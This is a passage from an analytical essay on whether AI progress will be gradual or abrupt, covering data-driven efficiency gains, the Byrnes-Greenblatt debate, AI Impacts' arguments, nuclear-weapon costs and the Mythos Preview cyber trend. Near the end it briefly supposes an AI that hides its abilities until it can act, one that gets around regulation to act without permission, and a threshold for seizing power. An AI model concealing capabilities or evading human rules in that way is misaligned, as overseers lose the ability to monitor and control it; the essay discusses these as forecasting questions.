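Much of the progress came from better data rather than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs and collections of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. At the largest scale they tested, newer data brought a 12-fold gain and newer designs a 3.7-fold gain. The newer collections covered far more of the internet and were filtered more carefully. People can keep improving both coverage and filtering year after year.

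Patel and Han's comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the largest innovation that Gundlach and colleagues found. It also used small models, which may benefit more than large ones from carefully chosen text. Patel and Han thought many newer designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which their measure would miss.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that better data and innovations whose benefits grow with scale both matter, but neither fully explains how fast efficiency has improved. Its author, Anson Ho, guesses that the computing power needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, though anywhere from twofold to fiftyfold is plausible. At a tenfold rate, DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times more efficient, although the two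 models' algorithms don't look that different.

Innovations that work best at large scale could still produce a jump if people overlook them for long enough. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a laboratory switching from LSTMs to transformers in 2023 would have made a 352-fold gain in efficiency, compared with 77-fold in 2017. Such an innovation might look unimpressive, or even harmful, in small experiments. A company could then be surprised by how well it works at full scale, although testing it there would take a great deal of computing power.

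### A missing method like the brain's

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in detail in *Foom & Doom 1* that the decisive algorithm is still missing. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that developers make up for this with enormous amounts of computing power and research.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex. He describes it as a roughly uniform learning system with about 100 million repeating units, which starts out random and learns nearly everything it knows. The instructions for building the brain fit into a fairly small genome, yet people have used that one basic design to invent farming, science and computers. Scientists have dozens of theories about how the cortex works, but none has produced a simulation that can do what people do. He concludes that there is a powerful learning algorithm still to be discovered.

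Byrnes expects this algorithm to be extremely efficient. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train and run an AI with human-level ability and speed, using a thousandth of the computing power that companies used to train language models in 2022. A thousandfold saving equals about five years of growth at 4.1-fold a year. The jump he predicts is much larger than that, because the 2022 models were far below human level.

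He also expects that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence will take very little further research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, assumes millions of person-years. The sudden change would not require the AI to improve itself, because people could make the last few improvements.

Byrnes concedes that such breakthroughs are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential. His exceptions include Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He compares the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that nobody had proved when he wrote in 2025, despite a $1 million prize. He thinks many proofs are elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover. He expects language models to help researchers find the algorithm, but only in the way that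 earlier tools such as search engines have helped with research.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would use a less efficient version of the method on a huge cluster of chips. He expected that system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year earlier. Developers might also combine the new method with language models, so that it improved existing systems before it replaced them.

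Byrnes challenged gradualists to say what would slow progress. If the missing ingredient easily brings large gains, progress can be gradual only if some other obstacle holds the AI back for years while still letting it be impressive. He could not think of one. If researchers got stuck, they could consult about 100,000 existing papers on how the brain works.

Greenblatt answered that the first useful version might be inefficient, needing 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, and that researchers would need time to close that gap. Closing it would take three years at Ho's estimated tenfold improvement a year, and from under two years to about ten across his plausible range. Ho's figures describe language models, though, and a new method might improve faster.

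Greenblatt also doubted that a simple idea must be quick to perfect. He thought a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet the field needed many years of research to develop one. Another participant pointed out that natural selection builds brains in small steps, each of which must be useful. If the brain's algorithm contains 20 innovations, an AI with only some of them should already be useful, and finding the rest could take a long time. Someone else objected that engineers copying a modern steam engine piece by piece might not get it to work until they fitted the last piece, even though the original engine developed gradually.

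Another reason Byrnes expected a sudden change was the way a brain-like AI would learn. Language models become useful early because they imitate what people write. A brain-like AI would have to work out nearly everything for itself, as AlphaZero did, so most of the effort would come before it was useful. Greenblatt thought developers could get useful results sooner by adding imitation to the new method. Byrnes expected this to do more harm than good, because a person who automatically repeated what others say would probably understand less.

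Greenblatt questioned the comparison with AlphaZero too. He estimated that such a system needs 30 to 300 times more computing power to go from the level of a skilled human to far above the best human. Byrnes had also compared today's language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that those programs played quite well, so the comparison suggests that language models will do a large share of human work before the new method arrives.

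Byrnes clarified that he was predicting only that superintelligence would come soon after the new kind of AI first did impressive things that language models can't. This claim is easier to defend, but the jump it predicts gets smaller as language models improve, because a brain-like AI must be closer to completion before it can do anything they can't, and it will add less when it does.

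## Whether the first human-level AI would start far above earlier systems

Byrnes expects a new kind of AI to do little that is impressive until it is nearly finished, and then to be far better than all earlier systems. AI Impacts considered a more general argument that does not depend on a theory of intelligence. Some new technologies are impressive in some respect from their first working version, so human-level AI might be impressive from the start in a respect that matters. The group called this *starting high*.

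### First appearances

The argument uses a gap in the evidence for gradual progress. AI Impacts left first appearances, such as the first Xootr scooter, out of its base rate, partly because without earlier progress there is no past rate to measure a jump against. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* requires at least two earlier data points to establish a trend before anything can count as a jump. AI Impacts also excluded first appearances because they are common and usually dull, since every measure that starts at zero and later rises has one.

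Some jumps from zero are more interesting than others. The first roller coaster raised the number of roller coasters from zero to one, but it also raised the record for joy caused by a roller coaster from zero to some positive amount. We can't infer how high a measure like that will start from a low base rate for other jumps. AI Impacts judged whether a starting value was "high" by its effect on society, because it couldn't measure the jump in years of past progress when there had been none.

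The first aeroplane shows that a new technology can start high on some measure. It did not go far, fast or high, but it was about 40 feet wide, and nobody had first built flying machines that were tiny or only slightly larger than an albatross. Width has little effect on society, but if unimportant measures can start high, perhaps important ones can too.

### Reasons to expect it of AI

AI Impacts listed three reasons why human-level AI might be especially likely to start high:

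- Novelty: it would be the first member of an unusually new class of things, so it may begin progress on measures that have never moved before.
- Eventual value: a mature version would be far beyond present abilities in many respects, so the first working version may be unusually powerful as well.
- No useful poor versions: it may be hard to build an AI of this kind that works, but works badly.

The novelty argument is weaker now than it was in 2018. Human-level AI would have been very new when AI meant chess programs and image classifiers, but it would be less so today. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* arranges the discoveries behind language models as an evolutionary tree, from the neural networks of the 1950s through the transformer in 2017 to the reasoning models of 2024, and uses it to examine how much of a new paradigm human-level AI would need. A system that branched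 off recently would share most of its design with existing models and could probably match many of their abilities from the start. One that branched off much earlier, as Byrnes expects, would be new in the sense the argument requires.

AI Impacts knew of no tendency for the technologies that eventually matter most to cause the largest jumps when they first appear. Of the four kinds of jump it had documented by 2018, it thought only nuclear weapons were arguably very important. However, it had not searched for such a tendency, and four cases are too few to rule one out.

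AI Impacts said it did not understand the argument about poor versions well enough to explain it. It guessed that people might mean that intelligence depends on so few insights that anyone with a partial version would soon have a complete one. Or they might mean that AI could improve steadily through stages that are no use to anybody, as half a word processor is no use to a writer.

The group replied that if an ideal AI would be much smarter than a person, then people are a poorer version of it that still works. Humans also reached their level of intelligence without going straight on to something far higher. The usual explanation is that the brain's hardware is limited. AI developers can add hardware, so the human example shows that poorer versions can work, but not that AI would stay at human level for long.

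### Narrow and broad measures

AI Impacts' main reply applies to every technology. It can be set out as a deduction:

1. A measure matters only if it serves some goal that people care about.
2. People were usually pursuing that goal by other means before the new technology arrived.
3. There is therefore a broader metric on which the older means also score.
4. A new technology that starts high enough to matter must push the broader metric up suddenly.
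5. Sudden jumps in broader metrics are rare.
6. Technologies therefore rarely start high on anything that matters.

For example, suppose the first human-level AI had enough of some new trait to revolutionise the economy. It would also suddenly make people better at turning resources into profit, which businesses have always tried to improve.

The fourth step is easier to see in symbols. The best performance available to someone with a goal is the maximum over all the technologies that serve it:

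*B* = max(*P*₁, *P*₂, …, *P*ₙ)

If a new system performs at level *N*, then *B*, the best level so far, rises by *N* − *B* when *N* is larger and otherwise stays the same. If *B* had been rising by *r* a year, the jump equals (*N* − *B*)/*r* years of progress at that rate. The size of the jump therefore depends on the new system's lead over the previous best, not on its distance from zero.

Suppose a law firm's best combination of people and software can check 20 contracts for $1,000, and the number of contracts has been rising by 1 a year. If the first human-level AI can check 12 for the same money, the number that human-level AI can check goes from 0 to 12, but the firm keeps its old method. If the AI can check 24, the firm gets four years of progress at once. The AI would have to check 30 to cause a ten-year jump.

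The deduction does not rule out a high start. It changes the question from how good a technology is when it first appears to how far it exceeds existing ones, and the historical base rate applies again to that question. That base rate is less reliable for broad metrics than for technology in general, because only three of AI Impacts' trends measured overall value. The group acknowledged that it might have failed to look properly at very broad metrics when unusual technologies arrived.

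A small lead can also amount to a jump of many years if the best existing option is improving slowly. Explosives became about four times as powerful per kilogram in the thousand years before 1945. At that rate, an explosive only 15% more powerful than the best available would have been a hundred-year jump. In much intellectual work, the best existing option is a person with a computer. Where that combination improves slowly, an AI that was only slightly better could cause a jump of many years.

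AI Impacts concluded that no technology was likely to start high on an interesting measure, and that AI did not seem especially likely to. It said the argument for a high start would be more compelling if someone found a flaw in this deduction (such as a counterexample), historical data showing that valuable technologies tend to start high or cause jumps, or new reasons to expect this of AI in particular.

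### Bombs, missiles and aeroplanes

A counterexample would be a technology that started high on something important without causing a jump in any broader metric that people had already been improving. Nuclear weapons are an obvious candidate, but they fit the deduction because they caused a jump in explosive power per kilogram, which people had been improving for centuries. According to Grace, earlier explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT per kilogram to about twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power.

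The case looks different when cost is included. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, suggested that energy per dollar might be a better measure of progress if the aim was to explode things cheaply rather than lightly. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives rough estimates of the cost of as much explosive power as a ton of TNT:

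| Explosive | Cost in 2014 dollars |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bombs, production only | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, including development | $111,000 |
| 3,000 nuclear weapons planned by the United States in 2013 | $400 |

The figures for conventional explosives cover only the material, while those for nuclear weapons cover the whole bomb, so the comparison somewhat overstates the relative cost of nuclear weapons. Even allowing for this, the first nuclear weapons do not appear to have been good value compared with conventional explosives.

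Christiano thought the arguments for a jump were much stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other technology. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, he explained that there are only a few kinds of stored energy, with a huge gap between chemical and nuclear. Because a bomb depends on a chain reaction, engineers also cannot save money by making it weaker or less reliable, so early bombs were expensive rather than weak or unreliable. Christiano estimated that wartime bombs cost about as much per person killed as firebombing, even including development costs. By 1950 they were about ten times cheaper.

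One commenter objected to measuring bombs by cost and proposed measuring the time needed to destroy each target instead, because conventional bombers needed a whole campaign to destroy as much as one aircraft with a nuclear weapon could destroy in a single mission. The bomb started very high on that measure, but air forces had been trying to destroy targets quickly for years, so this is another jump in an existing metric. Others doubted that the United States' early lead was decisive. It had the only nuclear weapons for four years, but it had fewer than 100 as late as 1948 and had to deliver them in slow bombers.

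The bomb's history also suggests when a technology will start far above earlier ones. Grace noted that by the time people understood nuclear weapons were possible, it was already worth trying to build them on a huge scale. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* says physicists mostly came to think the weapons were possible from about 1939, and suggests that the prospect of a large jump may itself have attracted the money. Small annual investments would have made little sense if the project clearly needed an enormous sum. A contributor to *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* added that uranium and plutonium were scarce, which limited how much people could test the technology before making a useful version. AI companies, by contrast, have built and sold weak systems for years, and they can test small models cheaply.

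The first aeroplanes performed poorly on the measures that mattered. Passenger liners matched the 1903 Wright Flyer's top speed by about 1909. Grace calculates that if the Flyer had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Because aeroplanes could not make the crossing until 1919, they were far ahead of that trend when they first did.

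Intercontinental missiles had even less chance of starting slow and improving gradually. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it can reach a distant target only if it is already moving very fast when its engines stop. Grace estimates that the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, which is 70% of the speed of the first missiles and already hundreds of years ahead of the trend. People had been building shorter-range rockets for years, but none of them could cross the Atlantic at all.

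Under the deduction, a high start must cause jumps in broader metrics. Aeroplanes and missiles did cause such jumps, so they are not counterexamples, but they weaken the step that such jumps are rare. Four of Grace's ten large jumps (the two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight and the missile) came when a technology already used over shorter distances became able to cross an ocean. None of the four was the first version of its kind. A technology can start low, improve where it does not compete with the incumbent, and still be far ahead of the incumbent when they first compete.

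### Steeper learning curves

Soares's example of Google's search engine, from *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, resembles the starting-high argument. But people could already find web pages with other search engines and directories, so they gained only what Google added to those, however steeply it improved at first. Soares gave no figures for Google's lead over these earlier tools, so his example is not a counterexample to the deduction either.

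He thought the central question was instead whether most of the improvement in early human-level systems would come from existing systems moving up their own learning curves or from new systems starting on steeper ones. He said that nobody claimed AlphaZero's performance had jumped during training, but that it was more than AlphaGo with a little more practice. DeepMind had restructured AlphaGo's design, and the new system learned much faster.

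Grace answered that a leap during one system's training would matter only if it made that system much better than the previous one, and that in that case people should discuss that difference directly.

Suppose the law firm gets a new AI that learns to check contracts in an afternoon. Its climb from 0 to 20 adds nothing, because the firm can already check 20. If the AI levels off at 24, the firm gains four years of progress. If it continues to 100, the firm gains 80 years, even though the AI's learning curve has no break in it. Soares and Grace therefore agree that the new system should be compared with the old one. A steep curve matters if it carries the new system well past the old one before anyone has time to respond.

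Superconductors came close to doing this. Physicists had interpreted the standard theory as ruling out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a surprising ceramic that worked at around that temperature, not far above the existing trend. The next year a related ceramic worked at over 90 kelvin, and by 1988 the record was around 125. Someone who had looked only at the first ceramic would not have expected the large jump a year later.

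A contributor to the discussion of *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* gave a related reason to expect jumps, which is that a technology's first few innovations tend to be more abrupt than later ones. The steps towards the first aeroplane that could fly more than a few kilometres were abrupt, while airliners now change only modestly from year to year. On this view, human-level AI will belong to the abrupt early stage if it comes from a few new ideas, but not if it comes from modest progress on a mature technology. The contributor thought there was some reason to believe AI was already maturing. Another participant replied that simple discoveries with a large effect might still come late.

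Flight records do not clearly support this pattern. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, the only jump of more than ten years between 1903 and 1976 came in 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2 was 19 years ahead of the trend. But AI Impacts' method cannot detect a jump in the first two data points of a trend, so it would miss some of the abrupt early steps the contributor had in mind.

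Smooth records can hide large innovations too. *Researcher incentives* gives the example of batch normalisation, the training technique that Yudkowsky mentioned. Removing it would make current image-recognition systems much worse, but when it was introduced it lowered the record error rate on ImageNet, a standard test, only from 4.94% to 4.82%. The gain was probably this small because its developers stopped improving their system once they had beaten the record. When researchers do this, new methods first appear only slightly better than old ones. A company that kept its work secret would have less reason to stop so early, so a smooth public record is weaker evidence about what such a company might reveal.

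### Before or after it would be a big deal

Christiano thought the issue came down to whether developers build the first version of a technology before or after the point at which it would be a very big deal. If they build it before that point, the first version is weak and people watch its importance grow, whereas a first version built later is already powerful, as the atomic bomb was. Christiano expected developers to build AI systems generally somewhat before that point.

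He raised this question when Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed Codex, a model that writes code, in September 2021. Yudkowsky said that Codex had suddenly appeared at a surprisingly high level, and he expected its ability to jump further and some others to imitate it. Christiano asked why Yudkowsky thought the level was high, since the first demonstration was "weak enough to be almost useless".

Yudkowsky answered that the next-best coding assistant had not been useful at all. Christiano replied that Codex wasn't useful yet either. Yudkowsky had not tried Codex, but he had seen some programmers say it was useful. He doubted that the previous assistant could have written a simple asteroids game, even in a demonstration as rigged as Codex's. Christiano agreed that Codex's demonstration was radically better.

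Yudkowsky and Christiano were using different measures. Yudkowsky looked at what a coding assistant could do in a demonstration, and he was right that Codex started high on that measure. Christiano asked how much Codex added to what programmers could already do without it, which is the broader metric in AI Impacts' deduction. The two measures can give different results because a program that produces an impressive game can still save a professional very little time.

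Yudkowsky also said he was comparing Codex with assistants the public could already use, not with earlier prototypes inside OpenAI. This matters because a company's internal progress may be smooth even if the public sees only occasional large steps. Christiano later said that the size of the steps would depend on arbitrary decisions about when to release a system.

Christiano expected Codex to quickly reach a starting revenue of under $10 million a year, and then to double it annually. Such growth would be smooth but fast, since ten doublings would turn $10 million into about $10 billion. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap in two years and programmers adopted it everywhere.

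They tried to turn this into a bet on whether Codex's income would follow a smooth exponential curve or a jumpier one, but found two problems. Programmers might take time to adopt a tool that had suddenly improved, which would make income look too smooth. Competition might also keep prices low, so companies would earn much less than the value they created.

More generally, Christiano would be surprised if research spending produced something worth much more than it cost, though a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case chosen because it went well. He also thought there should be precedents for what Yudkowsky called a "weird powerful prototype", which goes straight from doing nothing to having a large impact. Yudkowsky suggested AlphaFold 2 as a precedent. Christiano said he did not know what it was good for, but guessed that its value was fairly small.

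Christiano allowed for something like Soares's steep curves. He said a new competitor improving at a faster rate could produce a giant gain. The result would depend on whether people first built the new kind of system when it was slightly worse than its predecessor or when it was already a big leap forward. He was betting that they would build it while it was slightly worse. His bet depends on how soon developers notice a promising approach, and large investments in AI improve its odds because more people are looking.

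### From GPT-3 to Mythos

General-purpose language models have so far fitted Christiano's answer. GPT-3 started with great breadth, since it could attempt almost any task that someone could put into words, but it did many of those tasks badly. Its smaller versions could hardly do simple arithmetic. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that GPT-3 was not transforming society because it was below the threshold for doing so. Developers therefore built the first very general systems well before such systems had a large impact, and they have improved since.

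A more recent test is Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic introduced in April 2026. Anthropic considered its hacking abilities so dangerous that it gave the model to selected organisations first, through Project Glasswing, so they could secure important software. Anthropic described the model as a leap in both finding software flaws and building exploits, which use those flaws to attack a system.

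Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit building, into a single index. Scores had followed a straight line since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Mythos Preview also stood out in Anthropic's own tests, where it could often build an exploit that let an attacker run any code they liked, which earlier models could rarely do.

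The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws in May 2026 were 262% above their 2025 level. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so people were also searching much harder. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked software library, had reportedly already used several AI tools on it. When Mythos Preview was then used on curl, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

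Other assessments describe a large step in a field that was already moving fast. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported continued improvement on hacking puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the policy research institute IAPS, notes that models had sophisticated hacking abilities throughout 2025 and that Claude Opus 4.6 had made a notable jump only two months before Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview is therefore not an example of the first system in a new class starting at a high level.

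Some of Mythos Preview's lead also depended on release timing. Anthropic had an earlier version that scored very close to GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index. If Anthropic had released that version first, the public would have seen two smaller steps, as Christiano's remark about release decisions suggests.

By AI Impacts' standard, Mythos Preview was nowhere near a substantial discontinuity. A ten-year jump is about 17 times as large as a seven-month one, and the top of Epoch AI's range is only about a ninth of ten years. But the standard is very demanding in a field that moves this fast. If an ability doubles every six months, a seven-month lead is a little over one doubling, while a ten-year jump is 20 doublings, or about a millionfold gain. An AI system could become dangerous with a much smaller jump than that. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Mythos Preview did not break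 the trend, given its size and the time that had passed, but that its hacking abilities had still crossed a threshold and become "quite scary".

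## Small technical gains that bring large payoffs

Mowshowitz thinks Mythos Preview kept to the trend but crossed a threshold. This is an instance of what AI Impacts calls the *payoff threshold* argument. AI technology may improve smoothly while something that depends on it, such as economic value or the ability to take over the world, jumps. Similarly, boatbuilders might spend decades making each boat slightly better than the last before they build one that can reach the next island, whose owner would then have a new island to trade with or conquer.

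This argument challenges Christiano's claim that a slightly cruder version of a powerful AI would have almost as much impact. It doesn't depend on a missing algorithm or a new kind of technology.

### The gun example

AI Impacts replied that theory gives more reason to expect smooth progress in things people care about directly, such as economic value, than in technical measures. If people expect an improvement to bring an unusually large gain, they will work harder to get it, until the extra effort offsets much of the gain.

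Suppose guns fire at 100 metres per second and extra speed is only slightly useful, except that a gun firing at just over 500 metres per second is 100 times as useful as one firing at just under 500. Buyers would pay 100 times as much for the faster gun, so manufacturers will try to make it even if it costs nearly 100 times as much to produce. When they succeed, the speed of guns jumps. But at that cost, manufacturers earn little extra profit, and buyers get a gun that is much better but much more expensive.

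The Paris Gun of 1918, one of the ten large jumps in Grace's list, shows that a technical record can jump without much gain in value. It fired shells about 25 miles into the air, compared with about one mile for the previous record Grace knew of. But it was a poor weapon. It carried a small payload, its barrel needed frequent replacement, and it was only accurate enough to hit a city, though Germany wanted it to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

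### A worked model

In a 2015 post, Grace described how falling costs could keep progress smooth. If many possible projects each get a little cheaper every year, one that is a great bargain this year was already a good bargain last year, so someone would have done it then.

Combining this with the gun example gives a simple model. Let an ordinary gun, which fires at 100 metres per second, have a cost of 1 and a value of 1. A gun that fires at 500 has a value of 100. Suppose the cost of a gun with speed *v*, after *t* years, is:

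cost = 1 + ((*v*/100)³ − 1) × 0.9^*t*

The second term is the extra cost of speed, which rises steeply with *v* and falls by 10% a year. At the start, a gun that fires at 300 metres per second costs as much as 27 ordinary guns and is only slightly more useful than one, so nobody makes it. The 500-metre gun costs as much as 125 ordinary guns. Dividing its value by its cost gives its value for money, on a scale where an ordinary gun scores 1:

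| Year | Cost of the 500-metre gun | Value for money |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 113 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 101 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 91 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 44 | 2.26 |
| 20 | 16 | 6.22 |

Manufacturers start making the fast gun in year 3. The record speed jumps from 100 to 500, but buyers get only 9% more for their money. The gain could not be much bigger, because the gun would then have been worth making a year earlier. If ordinary guns had been getting 3% cheaper every year, a 9% gain would equal about three years of progress, well short of a ten-year jump.

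After that, value for money improves by over 10% a year as the fast gun keeps getting cheaper. The threshold speeds up progress without causing a large jump in value.

### When the model fails

The model assumes that people know about the threshold in advance. If nobody realises until year 20 that 500 metres per second is special, buyers suddenly get 6.2 times as much for their money, equivalent to about 60 years of progress at 3% a year. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is in this position, since nobody knows where its thresholds are.

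Investors may hesitate even when they know that a small technical gain would bring a large payoff. The first transatlantic telegraph cable showed in 1858 that messages could cross the ocean, but the second working cable came eight years later. Grace attributes most of the delay to a lack of support. One man, Cyrus Field, seems to have led all five attempts to lay a cable, and she thinks he may have brought fast communication across the Atlantic forward by years.

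Investors must also expect to collect most of the value they create. If a manufacturer expects rivals to copy its gun, leaving it with a tenth of the value, it will wait until year 25, when the cost falls below 10. Society then gets about ten times as much value for its money as it did from ordinary guns.

Sometimes the improvement depends on a discovery nobody has made, and no amount of money can buy it until someone makes that discovery. After that, its cost could be anywhere in the table. This is the argument from a missing algorithm again.

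It also matters whether people can get part of the payoff for part of the price. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* from AI Impacts compares this to buying toothpaste. If shops sold toothpaste only in large buckets, you would probably buy one and consider it a good deal, but it's a bad deal if you can buy a small tube. Similarly, if a gun that fired at 300 metres per second had a value of 30, it would be worth making at its starting cost of 27, and speed would rise in stages.

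A payoff that comes only in one piece doesn't by itself contradict the model, because the project can still be a poor investment at first. The model fails if the project is worthwhile but nobody can afford it. Suppose a project costs 5% of a country's annual output and would return 50% of annual output. The government may be unable to raise the money, even though the return is ten times the cost. If it finally pays when the cost has fallen to 1%, it gets back 50 times what it spent.

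Christiano allowed that a technology could be much better than its predecessors as soon as it was possible if its fixed cost was a significant share of national output and nobody could lower that cost by accepting higher running costs. He thought this was rare because people can usually start with something small and inefficient, as AI developers do when they train small models.

Contests are different because only the winner gains. If two companies compete for a prize worth 100 and have equal chances, each may spend up to 50. If both do, their spending equals the prize, so total value doesn't jump. But the winner doubles its money and the loser gets nothing, so their relative power can jump.

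War can make the payoff from a small technical gain much larger. One contributor to the discussion of *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* argued that giving one side four extra years of progress in almost any important technology would have changed the outcome of the Second World War. Fighter aircraft four years ahead of the enemy's would have given that side total control of the air, and a four-year lead in manufacturing would have let it outproduce the other side two to one. On this view, ordinary technologies can have abrupt military payoffs, but only for a side that gets years ahead. Rivals who understand this will spend heavily to stay close.

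### What the first atomic bombs cost

AI Impacts thought nuclear weapons supported its reply because they brought a jump in explosive power but not clearly in cost-effectiveness. However, the sources behind its cost estimates provide little evidence.

The production cost comes from an anecdote. Just before the Nagasaki mission, an admiral asked the pilot, Charles Sweeney, if he knew how much the bomb cost, and Sweeney said about $25 million. That is about $335 million in 2014 dollars, or $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. The higher estimate of $111,000 per ton comes from dividing the whole project's cost, about $20 billion, among the nine bombs made by the end of a 1946 test series.

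The price of TNT, 44 cents a pound, comes from a 1918 congressional hearing. AI Impacts treated it as a 1920 price, which gave about $10,500 a ton in 2014 dollars. American consumer prices rose by about a third between 1918 and 1920, so the figure should be nearly $14,000. Even the corrected figure is based on a price from the First World War, more than 25 years before the atomic bomb.

Grace's 2015 post has a problem too, because it compares a $25 million bomb with $21 million worth of TNT but gives the bomb's power as 200 kilotons. That much TNT would have cost about $176 million at 44 cents a pound, so the comparison makes sense only for a bomb of about 20 kilotons.

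With the corrected TNT price, the bomb cost about 1.2 times as much to produce as TNT with the same explosive power, or eight times as much including development. Even if these figures are wrong by a factor of several, explosive power per dollar did not jump nearly as much as power per kilogram, which rose more than 2,000-fold. However, AI Impacts had no earlier price trend for explosives, so it could not measure a jump in years of earlier progress. That further weakens the evidence that measures of overall value rarely jump.

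Air forces also have to deliver their explosives. Grace pointed out that an atomic bomb needs one plane while the equivalent in small bombs needs many, and that planes and crews appear to cost much more than the bombs. If each plane carried 10 tons, delivering 20,000 tons would take 2,000 flights. She generally expected progress to be smoother on measures closer to what people care about, but thought the reverse might be true here. Christiano compared atomic bombing with firebombing by deaths instead of energy, which is closer to what the weapons did, and still found roughly equal costs during the war.

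Even if the costs were similar, the explanation from the gun example may not apply. Grace decided that nuclear weapons did not fit her model of falling costs. Physicists had only recently come to think such weapons possible, so nobody had been putting off building them until they were cheaper.

*What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that America, being at war, may have used up the gain in another way, by paying to get the bomb sooner until it was only about as cost-effective as older weapons. AI Impacts notes that around half the project's cost went on enriching uranium by several methods at once, and that other countries' later projects were much cheaper. It calls this explanation speculative, but it fits the central idea of the gun example, that buyers spend most of an expected gain in advance.

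With the atomic bomb, America paid about as much for destruction as it would have with older weapons, but its military power still jumped because a single plane could now destroy a city. Similarly, if a company spent nearly the full value of a powerful AI on building it, the company's profits might not jump, but its power over everyone else still could.

*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, by AI Impacts, explains that Yudkowsky's analogy between AI and a nuclear chain reaction concerns the sudden change in a single pile at critical mass, not the jump in the power of bombs. Because the analogy is about a self-amplifying process, data on the cost of bombs can't refute it.

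### From technology to impact

Yudkowsky's broader reply, in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), is that smooth technological progress need not produce smooth impact. He argues that a jump can occur either when technology produces cognition, meaning what a system can work out, or when that cognition affects the world.

His example of the first was AlphaGo's break with the trend in Go. For the second, he pointed out that AlphaFold 2 was accurate enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape, while the original AlphaFold was not. He added that neither had yet had much impact on the real world.

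Language models may be another example. Yudkowsky and Soares write on the website of *If Anyone Builds It* that researchers can draw graphs on which the transformer was only a modest improvement over competing designs, even though it led to AI that was far more useful in practice. But they also say that the transformer appeared in 2017 and that chatbots based on it matured in 2022. Because of that five-year gap, the example is better evidence that a large payoff can fail to show up on technical graphs than that the payoff arrives suddenly.

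People's reactions can also be abrupt. Yudkowsky noted that a year before the 11 September 2001 attacks, there was not necessarily a news story a tenth as big. Similarly, a slightly worse AI might not produce a result exciting enough to persuade a company's board to spend $100 million on a larger version. This is a problem for the gun example, in which investors respond to a payoff before anyone has demonstrated it.

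Yudkowsky thought regulation could keep AI's impact flat even as its abilities grew. He expected AI to be able to drive cars, but the cars would stay off the roads unless the AI could also get officials to allow them. Flawless translation would not open borders to trade and workers, because language is only one of the barriers. He argued that people could already double world output by opening borders and building more houses, but the law prevents them, and it would prevent AIs from building houses too. He thought the impact would jump once an AI could act without anyone's permission.

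Suppose AI could add 1% to world output this year and this potential gain doubles every year, but regulation holds the actual gain at 1%. After five years, AI could add 32%. If an AI then got around the regulation, output could rise by 31 percentage points almost at once, even though AI's abilities had grown smoothly.

Christiano accepted that delay could have this effect. He told Yudkowsky that a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. They disagree partly about whether anything will hold AI back long enough for this to happen. Large potential gains give companies a reason to lobby for new rules or move to countries with looser ones, and AI companies need less outside permission to use AI in their own research than to use it in medicine or construction. But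 valuable changes can remain illegal for a long time, as they have in housing.

### Why AI in particular

AI Impacts also objected that even if jumps in value were common, the argument would not explain why AI should be especially likely to cause one. Boats, guns and aeroplanes all have thresholds too, and the historical base rate already includes their effects. The group called the argument weak and said that finding such jumps to be common would strengthen it only slightly.

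AI might have thresholds that other technologies lack, such as overtaking human competitors or removing the last person from a job. Yudkowsky's example of an AI that waits to act until it can hide everything suggests another, since technologies such as boats don't conceal what they can do. Developers might hold back too. Yudkowsky imagined a company whose AI could design advanced nanotechnology, though not well enough to prevent a catastrophe. The company would wait, because demonstrating this ability would attract unwelcome attention.

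The gun example explains why the economic value of AI might rise smoothly, since companies compete to sell useful systems and will pay for improvements in advance. But customers are not paying for an AI that can seize power from them, so competition would not smooth out gains in that ability. A company could reach the threshold for taking over while paying for something else, such as better hacking or persuasion. Nobody has shown that AI has such a threshold, but AI Impacts' verdict of "weak" is better supported for economic value than for the ability to take over the world.

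## From assisting workers to replacing them

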